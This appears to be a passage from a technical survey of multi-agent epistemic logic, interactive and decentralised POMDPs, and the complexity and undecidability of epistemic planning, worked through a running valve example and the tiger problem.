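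*Multiagent Only Knowing in Dynamic Systems* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2014) covers actions and several agents, but not noise. Its logic can express that all Alice knows is that Bob knows only the rules of the game. Each world specifies what is true after every possible sequence of actions. An agent's state of mind consists of worlds paired with possible states of mind of the other agent, nested to a fixed depth.

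Each action has a sensing result for each agent, so Anne can learn from *read* whether the valve is open, while Bob learns only that she knows. But the logic evaluates every agent's knowledge after the same sequence of actions, so it cannot represent Bob failing to notice that Anne turned the valve. This restriction lets Belle and Lakemeyer reduce questions about knowledge after actions to ordinary first-order reasoning about the initial situation.

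*Actions, Continuous Distributions and Meta-Beliefs* (Belle, 2023) presents a logic that covers actions and noise, including continuous noise, for one agent. The meta-beliefs are the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, so the logic can't describe one agent's beliefs about another's. It also allows only finitely many fluents. *Concerning Measures in a First-order Logic with Actions and Meta-beliefs* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) allows infinitely many, but still only one agent. One of its examples has infinitely many boxes, each with an unknown number of balls, to which someone adds an unknown number more.

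*Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2024) covers degrees of belief for several agents, but not actions. In its logic, an agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a world and the other agents' states of mind. In an example from Feng and Lakemeyer's slides, Alice believes with probability 0.3 that a coin is fair, but is certain that Bob is certain it is fair. The four rows of the valve table also combine a world with a state of mind, so the logic can describe Bob's beliefs after Anne's reading, but it has no actions with which to model how the reading produces them.

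Only-believing also has a depth in this logic. If all Anne believes to depth 1 is that the valve is open, the logic leaves her beliefs about Bob undetermined. If that is all she believes to depth 2, she has no particular knowledge of what he believes about the world. Feng and Lakemeyer limit the depth because a definition covering all depths at once easily becomes circular. This limit prevents the logic from expressing common knowledge.

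| Work | Language | Noisy sensors and effectors | Actions | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Benthem and colleagues, with fact-changing events | propositional | yes | yes | yes |
| Belle and Lakemeyer | first-order | no | yes | yes |
| Belle | first-order, finitely many fluents | yes | yes | one agent |
| Liu and colleagues | first-order | yes | yes | one agent |
| Feng and Lakemeyer | first-order | degrees of belief only | no | yes |

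Fang and Liu's situation calculus covers all three features, but it uses plausibility rankings instead of probabilities. No published first-order logic seems to combine all three with degrees of belief. In August 2025, Lakemeyer's group at RWTH Aachen was still offering a thesis topic on updating several agents' higher-order beliefs after actions, *M.Sc. On the Progression of Higher-order Belief in Multi-agent Systems* (2025).

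*A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) presents a newer logic that covers several agents but again has no actions. It adds an operator for being confident of a quantity's value, with a threshold above one half so that at most one value can qualify. A modeller can use this operator to write Bob's conclusion after the ten readings as a single nested formula that means he is almost certain that Anne is confident of the valve's position, whichever it is.

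## Predicting agents who choose their own actions

Zettlemoyer and colleagues' filter required every agent's policy to be common knowledge. If Bob doesn't know how Anne decides when to turn the valve, he has to predict her actions from what she wants, what she can do and what she probably believes. An interactive POMDP makes this prediction part of the planning problem.

### One agent and a tiger

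A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models one agent that acts for reward and learns about the world only through noisy observations. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state and each observation, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after every action and observation, as Anne did with her gauge. A solution is a policy that maps each belief to the action with the highest expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless future in which later rewards count for less.

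In the one-agent version of the tiger problem, the agent can listen or open either door. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If it gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 110p − 100. With one step left, it should therefore open that door only if p is at least 0.9.

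A modeller can add a second person to a POMDP only as noise, for example by assuming that this person opens each door one time in ten. These frequencies stay the same whatever the person has heard.

### Putting the other agent into the state

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). Each of its states is a pair (s, m), where s is a physical state and m is a model of the other agent. An *intentional* model contains everything needed to work out what a rational agent will choose: its beliefs, actions, sensors and rewards, how it thinks the world works, and how far ahead it plans. A *subintentional* model is just a rule for producing actions, such as "choose each action with equal probability".

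By assumption, no agent can directly change or observe another agent's model. Anne can therefore change Bob's model only through something he observes, and she can learn about it only through her own observations, which may not include his actions.

The models can be nested, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom up. For the valve, they are:

- **Level 0.** Anne has probabilities only for the valve's position. She treats Bob's actions as noise, so her problem is an ordinary POMDP.
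- **Level 1.** Bob has probabilities for each combination of valve position and level-0 model of Anne. He solves her POMDP in each model to predict what she will do.
- **Level 2.** Anne has probabilities for each combination of valve position and level-1 model of Bob. She can predict what he will do given what he expects of her.

A level-1 belief can be about another agent's belief, so it has modal depth 2, and each further level adds one to the depth. The third part of the valve goal is that Bob believes Anne is sure. This is a level-1 belief, so Anne must plan at level 2 to pursue it.

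### Updating the belief

Suppose agent i has just done action a_i and received observation o_i. It updates its belief about the world and agent j in five steps:

1. For each pair (s, m), it solves m to find j's best action. If several actions are equally good, it gives them equal probability.
2. It works out how both actions together may have changed the physical state.
3. It considers each observation o_j that j may have received in the new state.
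4. It updates j's belief for each of these observations. If that belief is itself about i, this repeats the whole procedure one level down, until it reaches level 0.
5. It weights each result by the probability of its own observation, then normalises.

As a formula, this is

```
b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) × P(a_j | m) × T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j)
                 × O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) × O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j)
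```

T gives the probabilities of the next states, O_i and O_j give the probabilities of the two agents' observations, and β scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The sum covers every s, m, a_j and o_j for which updating m produces m′. In van Benthem and colleagues' update, the modeller had to supply the probability that each event occurs, but here P(a_j | m) comes from solving a model of what j wants and believes.

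### Two agents and a tiger

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-agent version, Anne and Bob can each listen or open either door, with the same rewards as before. If either opens a door, the tiger's next position is random. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85, and also gets evidence of what the other did. If the other opened a door, the listener hears a creak from the correct side with probability 0.9, and silence or a creak from the wrong side with probability 0.05 each. If the other listened, the listener hears silence with probability 0.9 and a creak from each side with probability 0.05. An agent that opens a door learns nothing from what it hears.

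Suppose Anne has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Bob has no idea either. She listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. She solves Bob's POMDP and concludes that he listened too. Her observation had probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right.

| Tiger | Bob heard | Bob's belief in "left" | Anne's probability before her observation | After it |
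|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.72 |
| left | right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.13 |
| right | left | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.02 |
| right | right | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.13 |

Anne now gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to Bob also leaning towards "left". If the same thing happens again, her belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97, and she gives probability 0.70 to Bob having heard two growls from the left. Two such growls would raise his own belief above 0.9, so if he has one step remaining, she expects him to open the right-hand door with probability 0.70.

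The POMDP with noise would still put this at 0.1, because it assumes that Bob's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is above 0.9 one time in ten. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's three-step example, Anne starts with no information about Bob's belief. After one growl from the left and silence, she predicts that he will listen with probability 0.966, while the POMDP with noise still gives 0.8.

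Modelling Bob also changes what Anne does. Suppose she starts out 90 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, then hears two growls from the right. Under the noise model, she gives "right" a probability of only 0.87 and should not open the left door. But if she heard a creak with the first growl, Bob has probably opened a door and reset the tiger. Her old belief then no longer applies, and both growls are evidence of the tiger's new position. If she is certain that he opened a door, her probability for "right" is 0.97, and she should open the left door. She can also predict that Bob will not open another door in the next two steps, because his earlier evidence no longer applies either.

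With one step to go, the two methods have the same expected reward. With two steps to go, the I-POMDP does better because Anne takes into account that Bob is also near the end of the game. With three, she also gains from tracking his beliefs, although she still does worse than she would alone.

### Why the nesting is finite

If Anne models Bob, who models Anne, and so on without end, no program can always compute her choices. Zettlemoyer and colleagues could allow infinite nesting because they fixed the agents' policies in advance. An agent that has to predict others' choices must stop at some level of nesting.

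A limit also leaves every agent unable to model some other agents fully. To predict Bob perfectly, Anne would have to model his model of her, including the model she is using to predict him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. A level-2 agent can therefore fail to predict a level-3 agent, and *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that the deeper reasoner can use this to manipulate the shallower one.

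Nested beliefs can be hard even to store. Anne's level-1 belief about the tiger gives, for each door, a curve over the possible values of Bob's probability. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves. The curves can have any shape, so describing them can take any number of parameters. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, prove that no program can represent these beliefs in full generality, so a builder has to restrict their form.

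### When level 0 is wrong

Every higher level depends on level 0. Suppose Anne reads her gauge, which is right 90 per cent of the time and which Bob cannot see, and then turns the valve. The turn works 80 per cent of the time, as before, and Bob starts with no opinion about the valve. If he assumes that she acts at random, he learns nothing about the reading from her action and believes to degree 0.9 that the valve is now closed. If she in fact turns it only after reading "open", he should infer that reading and believe only to degree 0.82 that the valve is closed, as Anne does.

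Economists use similar levels to describe how people play games. In the usual version, which *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) follows, a level-0 player picks every strategy with equal probability and a level-1 player gives the best response to that. According to *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), one experiment found no significant difference between people's unsophisticated choices and uniform play, but another, in which players explained their reasoning to a teammate, found a significant difference. In the second experiment, the more sophisticated players guessed level-0 behaviour fairly accurately, so a builder may do better to estimate that behaviour from data than to assume it is uniform.

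*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses "level 0" to mean random play in one condition and a single stated action in the other. A level-1 player therefore faces a different task in each condition, and its scores are not comparable even though the labels are the same.

Two agents can also fail to coordinate when their levels of reasoning about each other are not exactly one apart. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired language-model agents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. In one repeated game, both agents scored only when they chose different options. Pairs one level apart always got the maximum of 75 points. All other pairs scored 0 when they could see only the partner's last move, and averaged between 0 and 22 when they could see counts of all past moves. In a cooking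 game with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average, and the others took 84 to 100.

Such a mismatch causes recurring errors, such as two drivers repeatedly swerving to the same side. A builder can look for it by logging the probability the agent had assigned to each action it observed. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent makes a prediction at each of the three levels and tracks the errors. In one version, each wrong prediction multiplies that level's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so three errors reduce it to 5 per cent of its original value.

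This method only picks the best of the available levels, and all of them may be wrong. Alon and colleagues therefore have the agent check whether the other's behaviour is consistent with its model of the other. If not, the agent abandons the model for a defensive policy, which may mean leaving a game that still offers rewards. They report fairer outcomes and less exploitation in two games. A deeper reasoner that knows about the check can try to exploit that too, but has less freedom to do so.

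### Sampling other minds

A particle filter replaces a probability distribution with a set of samples, or particles. In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *interactive* particle filter, each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. To update Anne's belief, the filter:

1. solves the model of Bob in each particle and samples one of his best actions;
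2. samples the next physical state;
3. makes a copy of the particle for each observation Bob might have received and updates his belief in it, calling itself one level down if necessary;
4. weights each copy by the probability of Bob's observation times that of Anne's;
5. draws a new set of N particles according to these weights.

In the tiger problem, two particles are enough to start with, one for each door, both with Bob's belief at 0.5. They become four copies with the same normalised weights as the four rows of the table. Drawing only two of these copies would lose at least two of the four possibilities, so in practice the filter needs many more particles.

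Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the filter with a method that evaluates the belief on a regular grid, with as many grid points as the filter has particles. The table gives average times for one belief update on the computers of the time. In the machine problem, two agents maintain a machine with two parts that can fail. In the drone problem, a drone searches nine sectors for a target that may move.

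| Problem | Physical states | Level | Particles | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 s | 85 s |
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min 3 s |
| Machine | 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.93 s | 3 min 28 s |
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 8 min 27 s | 56 min 22 s |
| Drone | 36 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.3 s | 7 min 16 s |
| Drone | 36 | 2 | 200 | 11 min 10 s | could not run |

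With N particles at each level, the total grows exponentially with the level, so 1,000 particles at level 1 become a million at level 2.

Planning takes longer than updating, because the planner must evaluate every sequence of actions and observations. For the tiger at level 1, a four-step plan took 19 minutes, and the grid method ran out of memory after three steps. When the planner also sampled Anne's future observations instead of evaluating them all, a four-step plan took under 3 minutes and a seven-step plan took 12 minutes. A four-step plan for the drone still took two hours. The plans for the tiger were good. With 1,000 particles, the largest observed loss compared with the best plan was 0 for two-step plans and 2.76 for three-step plans. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's guaranteed bounds were much looser, at 41.5 and 77.6, and apply only to level 1.

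In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) reduce the computation by assuming that the other agent sees everything and thinks everyone else does too. The other agent's predicted action then depends only on the physical state, so the planner doesn't need to store beliefs about beliefs. They show that this is a good approximation when sensors and effectors are accurate. The assumption doesn't suit the valve goal, because if Bob sees everything, he can never be mistaken about the valve.

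### One designer for every agent

A decentralised POMDP, or DEC-POMDP, extends a POMDP to a team. Each agent has its own actions and observations, the next state depends on everyone's actions, and all agents share one reward. A designer computes a policy for each agent in advance, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

Agents don't need to store nested beliefs if a designer chooses all their policies in advance. The designer might tell Anne to read the gauge twice and turn the valve if either reading is "open", and tell Bob to start the pump after five minutes. Bob can follow his rule without considering what Anne believes, because the designer has already allowed for every reading she might get. This works only if Anne follows her rule. An I-POMDP suits the case where Bob meets an agent whose policy nobody designed and whose goals may differ from his.

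### Second-order models of people

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested whether a machine benefits from modelling what a person thinks it knows. They analysed data from 30 people who each taught a virtual learner to sort cards by a rule about their colour, fill, number or shape. The learner's second-order model, which estimated what the teacher thought it knew, included two biases a teacher might have, such as repeatedly showing cards that fit the rule and neglecting those that would exclude other rules. When this estimate differed enough from what the learner actually knew, the learner told the teacher, for example by saying that the rule seemed to be about shape but could still be about fill.

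Each person also taught two learners that had no model of the teacher. One sometimes made two statements about its own uncertainty when the second-order model would have made two, and the other did so at random moments. After two statements, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others (p < 0.003 in both comparisons). They also rated its feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. But they did not teach it significantly faster, and many could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP only to track beliefs and never solved it, so the study doesn't test planning with such models.

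Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, tested planning with two simulated agents. Before choosing an action, their planner goes through the other agent's possible actions, its own responses, and what each agent would then observe. In one task, two agents had to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid. Without a model of the other, both went through the centre and got stuck. When one had such a model, it went round the centre. In a second task, both agents headed for the only apple they knew of, until one predicted this and found another. The paper illustrates each result with a single example and gives no statistics over repeated runs. The planning agent also knew the other's goals, and it modelled the other's beliefs but not what the other believed about the planning agent's beliefs.

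Robots that try to make their goals obvious need another level of reasoning, because they must estimate what an observer will infer about those goals. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a robot that does this by converting its own planning problem into the observer's view of that problem.

### Compared with dynamic epistemic logic

| | DEL | I-POMDP | DEC-POMDP |
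|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | the planner, for everyone | each agent for itself | the designer, for everyone |
| "Bob believes that Anne is sure" | a goal formula | a reward that depends on Bob's model | not part of the state or reward |
| Common knowledge | a goal formula, checked by following links | out of reach at any finite level | not part of the state or reward |
| Error rates | none, unless the modeller adds probabilities | required | required |
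| Preferences | none | one reward function per agent | one shared reward function |
| Starting point | worlds and links | probabilities for states and models at every level | probabilities for states |

An I-POMDP needs far more data than an event model. Even the tiger problem, with two states, nine joint actions and six observations, requires 108 observation probabilities and 18 rewards for each agent. The modeller can estimate the probabilities by testing the sensors, but often has to guess another agent's rewards and initial beliefs.

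An I-POMDP can also directly reward only two of the three parts of the valve goal. A reward can depend on the physical state and on Bob's model, so Anne can earn a point when the valve is closed and another when Bob assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to her being sure. The reward cannot depend directly on her own belief, because that is not part of the state. A modeller can get round this by adding an action, "declare the valve closed", with a reward of 1 if she is right and −19 if she is wrong. Its expected reward is positive only if she believes the valve is closed with probability above 0.95.

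## How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists

Anne can reach the valve goal in one step, by turning the valve while Bob watches. On a larger problem, a planner may run all night and return nothing. Its user then needs to know whether no plan exists or the planner needs more time. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of the available actions leads from the initial state to the goal. A program can decide this for every classical planning problem, but no program can do so for every epistemic planning problem.

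### Complexity classes

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program stops with the right answer on every input. For decidable problems, complexity classes describe how much time or memory a program needs as the input grows. Here the input describes the initial state, the actions and the goal.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size | checking a belief in a given epistemic state |
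| NP | every "yes" has a proof that a program can check within such a time | planning with public announcements only |
| PSPACE | memory that grows no faster than a fixed power, and any amount of time | classical planning |
| NEXP | every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time | choosing policies for a team over a fixed number of steps |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | classical planning with an unknown initial state and no sensors |

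Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if a program can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. In a PSPACE planning problem with 30 fluents, the shortest plan can have about a billion steps, but a program can establish that such a plan exists without storing all of it.

### Checking a state, testing a formula, finding a plan

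Checking a formula in a given epistemic state takes polynomial time. A program can start with the smallest subformulas and mark the worlds where each is true. For a subformula about what an agent believes, it follows that agent's links once.

Checking a whole plan takes more computation, because the program must first work out the final state, which can be exponentially large. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015) that checking a plan is PSPACE-hard even if no action changes a fluent and no precondition mentions a belief.

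Deciding whether a formula can be true in any state is a separate problem. "Anne knows that the valve is open and that she doesn't know it" cannot be true in any state, so a task with this goal has no plan, whatever the actions. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1992 that this test is NP-complete for one agent under S5 or KD45 and PSPACE-complete for several. A modeller can run the test on a goal before searching for a plan, but the available actions may still be unable to achieve a goal that passes.

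Finding a plan is the hardest of these tasks. Checking whether a formula is true in a given state also becomes hard if the formula can say that a plan exists. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander proved that no program can always do this check if formulas can contain "after any number of these actions".

### Why classical planning always ends

With n fluents there are at most 2^n states. If a plan visits the same state twice, the planner can cut out everything between the two visits. So if there is a plan, there is one with fewer than 2^n steps, and a program that has tried all of those and failed can answer "no". The argument also works for a single agent who doesn't know the full state, because there are at most 2^(2^n) − 1 belief states, which is about four billion for five fluents.

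When agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs, the number of reachable epistemic states can be infinite. In the coordinated attack problem, each message adds a world that can't be merged with any other, so the generals never return to an earlier epistemic state. A program that tries all plans in order of length will still find a plan if there is one, but if there is none it may run forever.

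A problem with infinitely many states can still be decidable, and the coordinated attack belongs to a decidable class. Problems become undecidable when actions can use the growing state as a computer's memory. Bolander and Andersen (2011) showed how to turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a planning task for three agents that has a plan if and only if the machine eventually halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no program can decide for every planning task whether a plan exists.

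### What the actions may mention

Bolander and Andersen's machine wrote its symbols by changing fluents, but Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that the problem is undecidable even when all actions are purely epistemic. They encoded a two-counter machine, representing a count of n as a chain of n + 1 worlds that actions lengthen or shorten. The problem is undecidable with only two agents, even under S5. With one agent, decidability depends on principle 5, by which agents who don't believe something believe that they don't. Under S5 or KD45, which both include this principle, a planner can merge worlds until only finitely many states are left, so the problem is decidable. Without principle 5, it is undecidable even for one agent.

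The 2013 proof needed deeply nested preconditions. Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and François Schwarzentruber reduced the depth to 2 in 2016. The 2020 survey by Bolander and colleagues classified tasks by the modal depth of their preconditions and postconditions and left one case open, in which preconditions have depth 1 and there are no postconditions. Achilleos proved that this case is also undecidable in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026).

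| Preconditions | Postconditions | One agent, S5 or KD45 | One agent, without principle 5 | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluents only | none | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| fluents only | fluents only | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| depth 1 or more | none | NP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| depth 1 or more | fluents only | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
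| any | depth 1 or more | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |

"None" means that no action changes a fluent. In every row, the goal can have any depth. The last two columns assume no general conditions on the links, but the undecidability results for two or more agents also hold under S5.

Letting postconditions mention beliefs makes planning as hard as letting preconditions mention them, because an action can copy "Anne is sure" into a new fluent, which the next action's precondition can then test. If both may mention beliefs, even some very small domains are undecidable. Bolander and colleagues report that Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber found one in 2018 with two agents, six fluents and three actions. Its actions and goal are fixed and only the initial state varies, so even a planner written specially for that domain could not always decide whether a plan exists.

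### Why the first two rows are decidable

In the first row, the order of the actions does not matter. No action changes a fluent and every precondition is about fluents, so an event that is possible at a world stays possible there. A plan therefore only has to specify how many times to perform each action.

Repeating an action also stops having an effect. Tomasz Sadzik showed in 2006 that for a goal of depth d, an action with k events makes no further difference after k^d repetitions. Suppose someone secretly tells Anne that the valve is open, which takes two events, *told* and *nothing*. For a goal of depth 2, Sadzik's limit is 4. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber count the paths through the event model instead, which gives 3. (For this action, once is in fact enough. Telling Anne again changes nobody's beliefs.)

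A program can thus guess the numbers and check the result. Writing out the final state may take exponential memory, so the 2015 paper placed the problem in EXPSPACE. A year later, Charrier and colleagues showed that the program can describe each world by a list of counts instead of storing the whole state, which places the problem in PSPACE.

Once actions change fluents, the order of events matters. The gauge may show "open" before Anne turns the valve, but not after. Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu proved in 2013 that the second row is still decidable. Bolander and colleagues explain this with finite automata, machines that read a sequence of symbols and have a fixed number of internal states. After any plan, each world corresponds to a history, a starting world followed by the events that took place. To check whether a history is possible, an automaton only needs to store the current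 values of the fluents, which for the valve means "open" or "closed". Other automata read two histories side by side and check whether Bob can tell them apart. Standard operations combine these automata into one that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. A plan exists if this automaton accepts anything, and a program can then find a shortest one.

For a goal of depth d, Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber cite a bound on the running time that is a tower of d + 1 exponentials. The valve goal has depth 2, so its bound is 2^(2^(2^m)), where m grows as a power of the input size.

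### Actions that keep the state small

Plan existence is decidable for some classes of actions, whatever their preconditions mention. Bolander and colleagues call an action separable if no two of its events can happen at the same world. Each world then has at most one successor, so the state cannot grow. If every action is separable and none changes a fluent, each useful step deletes a world or a link. A plan therefore need not be longer than the description of the initial state, and plan existence is NP-complete. If separable actions may change fluents, plan existence is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

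The exact reading that Bob watches is separable, but the unseen reading and the noisy reading without probabilities are not, so both of these make the state grow.

In the table's first row, how hard the problem is also depends on the links between events. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete if the links of every event model form a chain, and PSPACE-complete if they form a tree.

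Limiting the length of the plan makes the problem decidable for all actions. It is PSPACE-complete as long as the limit is not exponentially large compared with the rest of the input.

### Tiles as paths of worlds

Achilleos's proof relies on a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. Each tile has a string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. Given a set of tiles, with unlimited copies of each, the question is whether some row of them reads the same on both lines. Here is a set of two:

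| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Tile 1 | 0 | 01 |
| Tile 2 | 11 | 1 |

Tile 1 followed by tile 2 reads 011 on both lines. Tile 2 followed by tile 1 reads 110 on the top line and 101 on the bottom. A program can decide whether any puzzle with only two tiles has a solution, but Post proved that no program can do this for all puzzles. Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that no program can do it even for all puzzles with five tiles.

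Achilleos translates each puzzle into a planning task that has a plan if and only if the tiles have a match. The simplest version has one agent and no condition on the links. Two paths of worlds start from the actual world, one for each line of the puzzle. Each path ends in a loop of two worlds, labelled 0 and 1, each linked to itself and to the other. The loop serves as a store of symbols, because following its links can produce any string.

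The task has these actions:

- *Add tile* (one action for each tile) inserts the tile's two strings just before the loops. Its event model has one event per symbol, which copies the loop world with that symbol, and another event that keeps the whole loop for later use.
- *Finish* deletes both loops, so the plan cannot add any more tiles.
- *Remove 0* and *remove 1* delete the last world of each path if it has the right symbol.

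With the two tiles above, this plan succeeds:

| Action | Top path | Bottom path |
|---|---|---|
| Add tile 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Add tile 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Finish | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Remove 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Remove 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove 0 | empty | empty |

Suppose the plan adds tile 2 first and later tries to remove a 0. The top path ends in 0, but the bottom path ends in 1, so the bottom path's last world stays and loses its link to a marker world that means "not failed". No later action can restore this link, because the product update links two worlds only if their predecessors were linked. The goal requires that the plan has added at least one tile, that both paths are empty and that both are still linked to the marker.

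Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because each test involves only a world and the worlds directly linked to it. For example, after *finish*, the last world of a path is the only one with no link to another symbol. Earlier proofs needed tests that reached further along the chain or actions that changed fluents.

Under S5 all links run both ways, so a path has no direction. For two S5 agents, Achilleos alternates between the agents' links along each path and puts a separator after every symbol. The construction also needs actions that are not separable, because a loop world has to satisfy two preconditions at once, one for the new symbol and one for keeping the loop. Otherwise the paths could not grow.

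### Noise without nested beliefs

Planning can also be undecidable for a single agent with noisy effectors. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 for POMDPs with an infinite horizon. Aucher and Bolander compare DEL planning to such a POMDP because neither limits the length of a plan.

Suppose Anne has two valves, A and B, with no gauge on either. At the start, each is open with probability 1/2. "Writing 1" on a valve opens it with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it alone. "Writing 0" closes it with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it alone. If x is the probability that the valve is open, then

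```
writing 0:  x′ = x/2
writing 1:  x′ = x/2 + 1/2
```

In binary, this puts the new symbol directly after the point and moves the other digits one place to the right. The valve starts at 0.1, or one half. Writing 0, 1 and 1 gives 0.01, then 0.101, then 0.1101, or 13/16. The probability contains the whole string in reverse, and different strings give different probabilities.

For each tile, Anne has one action that writes the top string on A and the bottom string on B. Using tile 1 and then tile 2 gives each valve a 13/16 probability of being open. The reverse order gives A a probability of 7/16 and B a probability of 11/16. By using one or more tiles, she can make the two valves equally likely to be open if and only if the tiles have a match. The valves have only four combinations of positions, but her probabilities can have any number of digits.

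A POMDP cannot reward equal probabilities directly, but it can reward passing a test. Anne writes each top string on two valves, A and A′, and each bottom string on B and B′, with independent errors. The test then makes one check at random:

- with probability 1/4, it passes unless A and A′ are both open;
- with probability 1/4, it passes unless B and B′ are both open;
- with probability 1/2, it passes if A and B are both open.

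If A is open with probability x and B with probability y, the chance of passing is

```
(1 − x²)/4 + (1 − y²)/4 + xy/2  =  1/2 − (x − y)²/4
```

The plan succeeds with probability 1/2 if x = y and with a lower probability otherwise. The wrong order of tiles, for example, gives 0.484. So no program can always decide whether Anne has a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1/2.

If later rewards are discounted, a program can approximate the best value as closely as its user likes, although no program can decide in general whether some policy is worth at least a given amount. The standard method, value iteration, extends the lookahead by one step each round. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, 90 rounds reduce the error to under 1 per cent of its initial size.

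### Fixed horizons and several agents

Whether a POMDP has a plan is decidable when the number of steps is fixed. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. The one-agent tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so ten steps allow 6^10, or about 60 million, sequences of actions and observations. A program can go through them one at a time and keep only the current one in memory.

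For a decentralised POMDP, a program cannot choose the actions for one course of events and forget them before going on to the next. Anne's action after hearing a growl from the left has to suit everything Bob may have heard, and Bob's actions have to suit everything she may have heard. In a three-step tiger problem where each agent hears only growls, each must choose an action for 7 possible observation histories, including the empty one. That makes 3^7 = 2,187 policies per agent and almost 4.8 million pairs. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to about 200 trillion. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method exists.

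An interactive POMDP is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary one, because an ordinary POMDP is the special case in which the other agent never acts. The computation required grows exponentially with the level of nesting, as it does for the particle filter. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that with unlimited nesting, a program can only approach the optimal solution.

| Model | Fixed number of steps | No limit |
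|---|---|---|
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Decentralised POMDP | NEXP-complete | undecidable |
| Interactive POMDP, finite levels | PSPACE-hard | undecidable |
| DEL with probabilities | decidable | undecidable |

In the POMDP results, input size is the length of the full list of states, whereas in the DEL results for fluents it is the length of a description that can be exponentially shorter. Problems in the same complexity class can therefore require very different amounts of computation in the two settings.

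Neither the 2020 survey nor Achilleos's paper covers DEL planning with probabilities, so the entries in the last row come from the arguments above. The tile actions for valves A and B are probabilistic event models for one agent, and their preconditions and postconditions mention only fluents. Van Benthem and colleagues' language can express "A and B are equally likely to be open" as a goal. Probabilities therefore make planning undecidable in the row of the first table where it is otherwise decidable for any number of agents. If the plan has a maximum length and all probabilities are fractions, a program can compute the result of every plan. This argument does not establish how hard the cases in between are, such as noisy sensors with actions that change no fluents.

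### Using the tables

A domain's row in the first table depends on the most deeply nested belief in any action's precondition or postcondition, so a single action can move the whole domain to another row. If the gauge is exact, the preconditions and postconditions for reading it and turning the valve contain only fluents, so plan existence is decidable even if Bob sometimes looks away.

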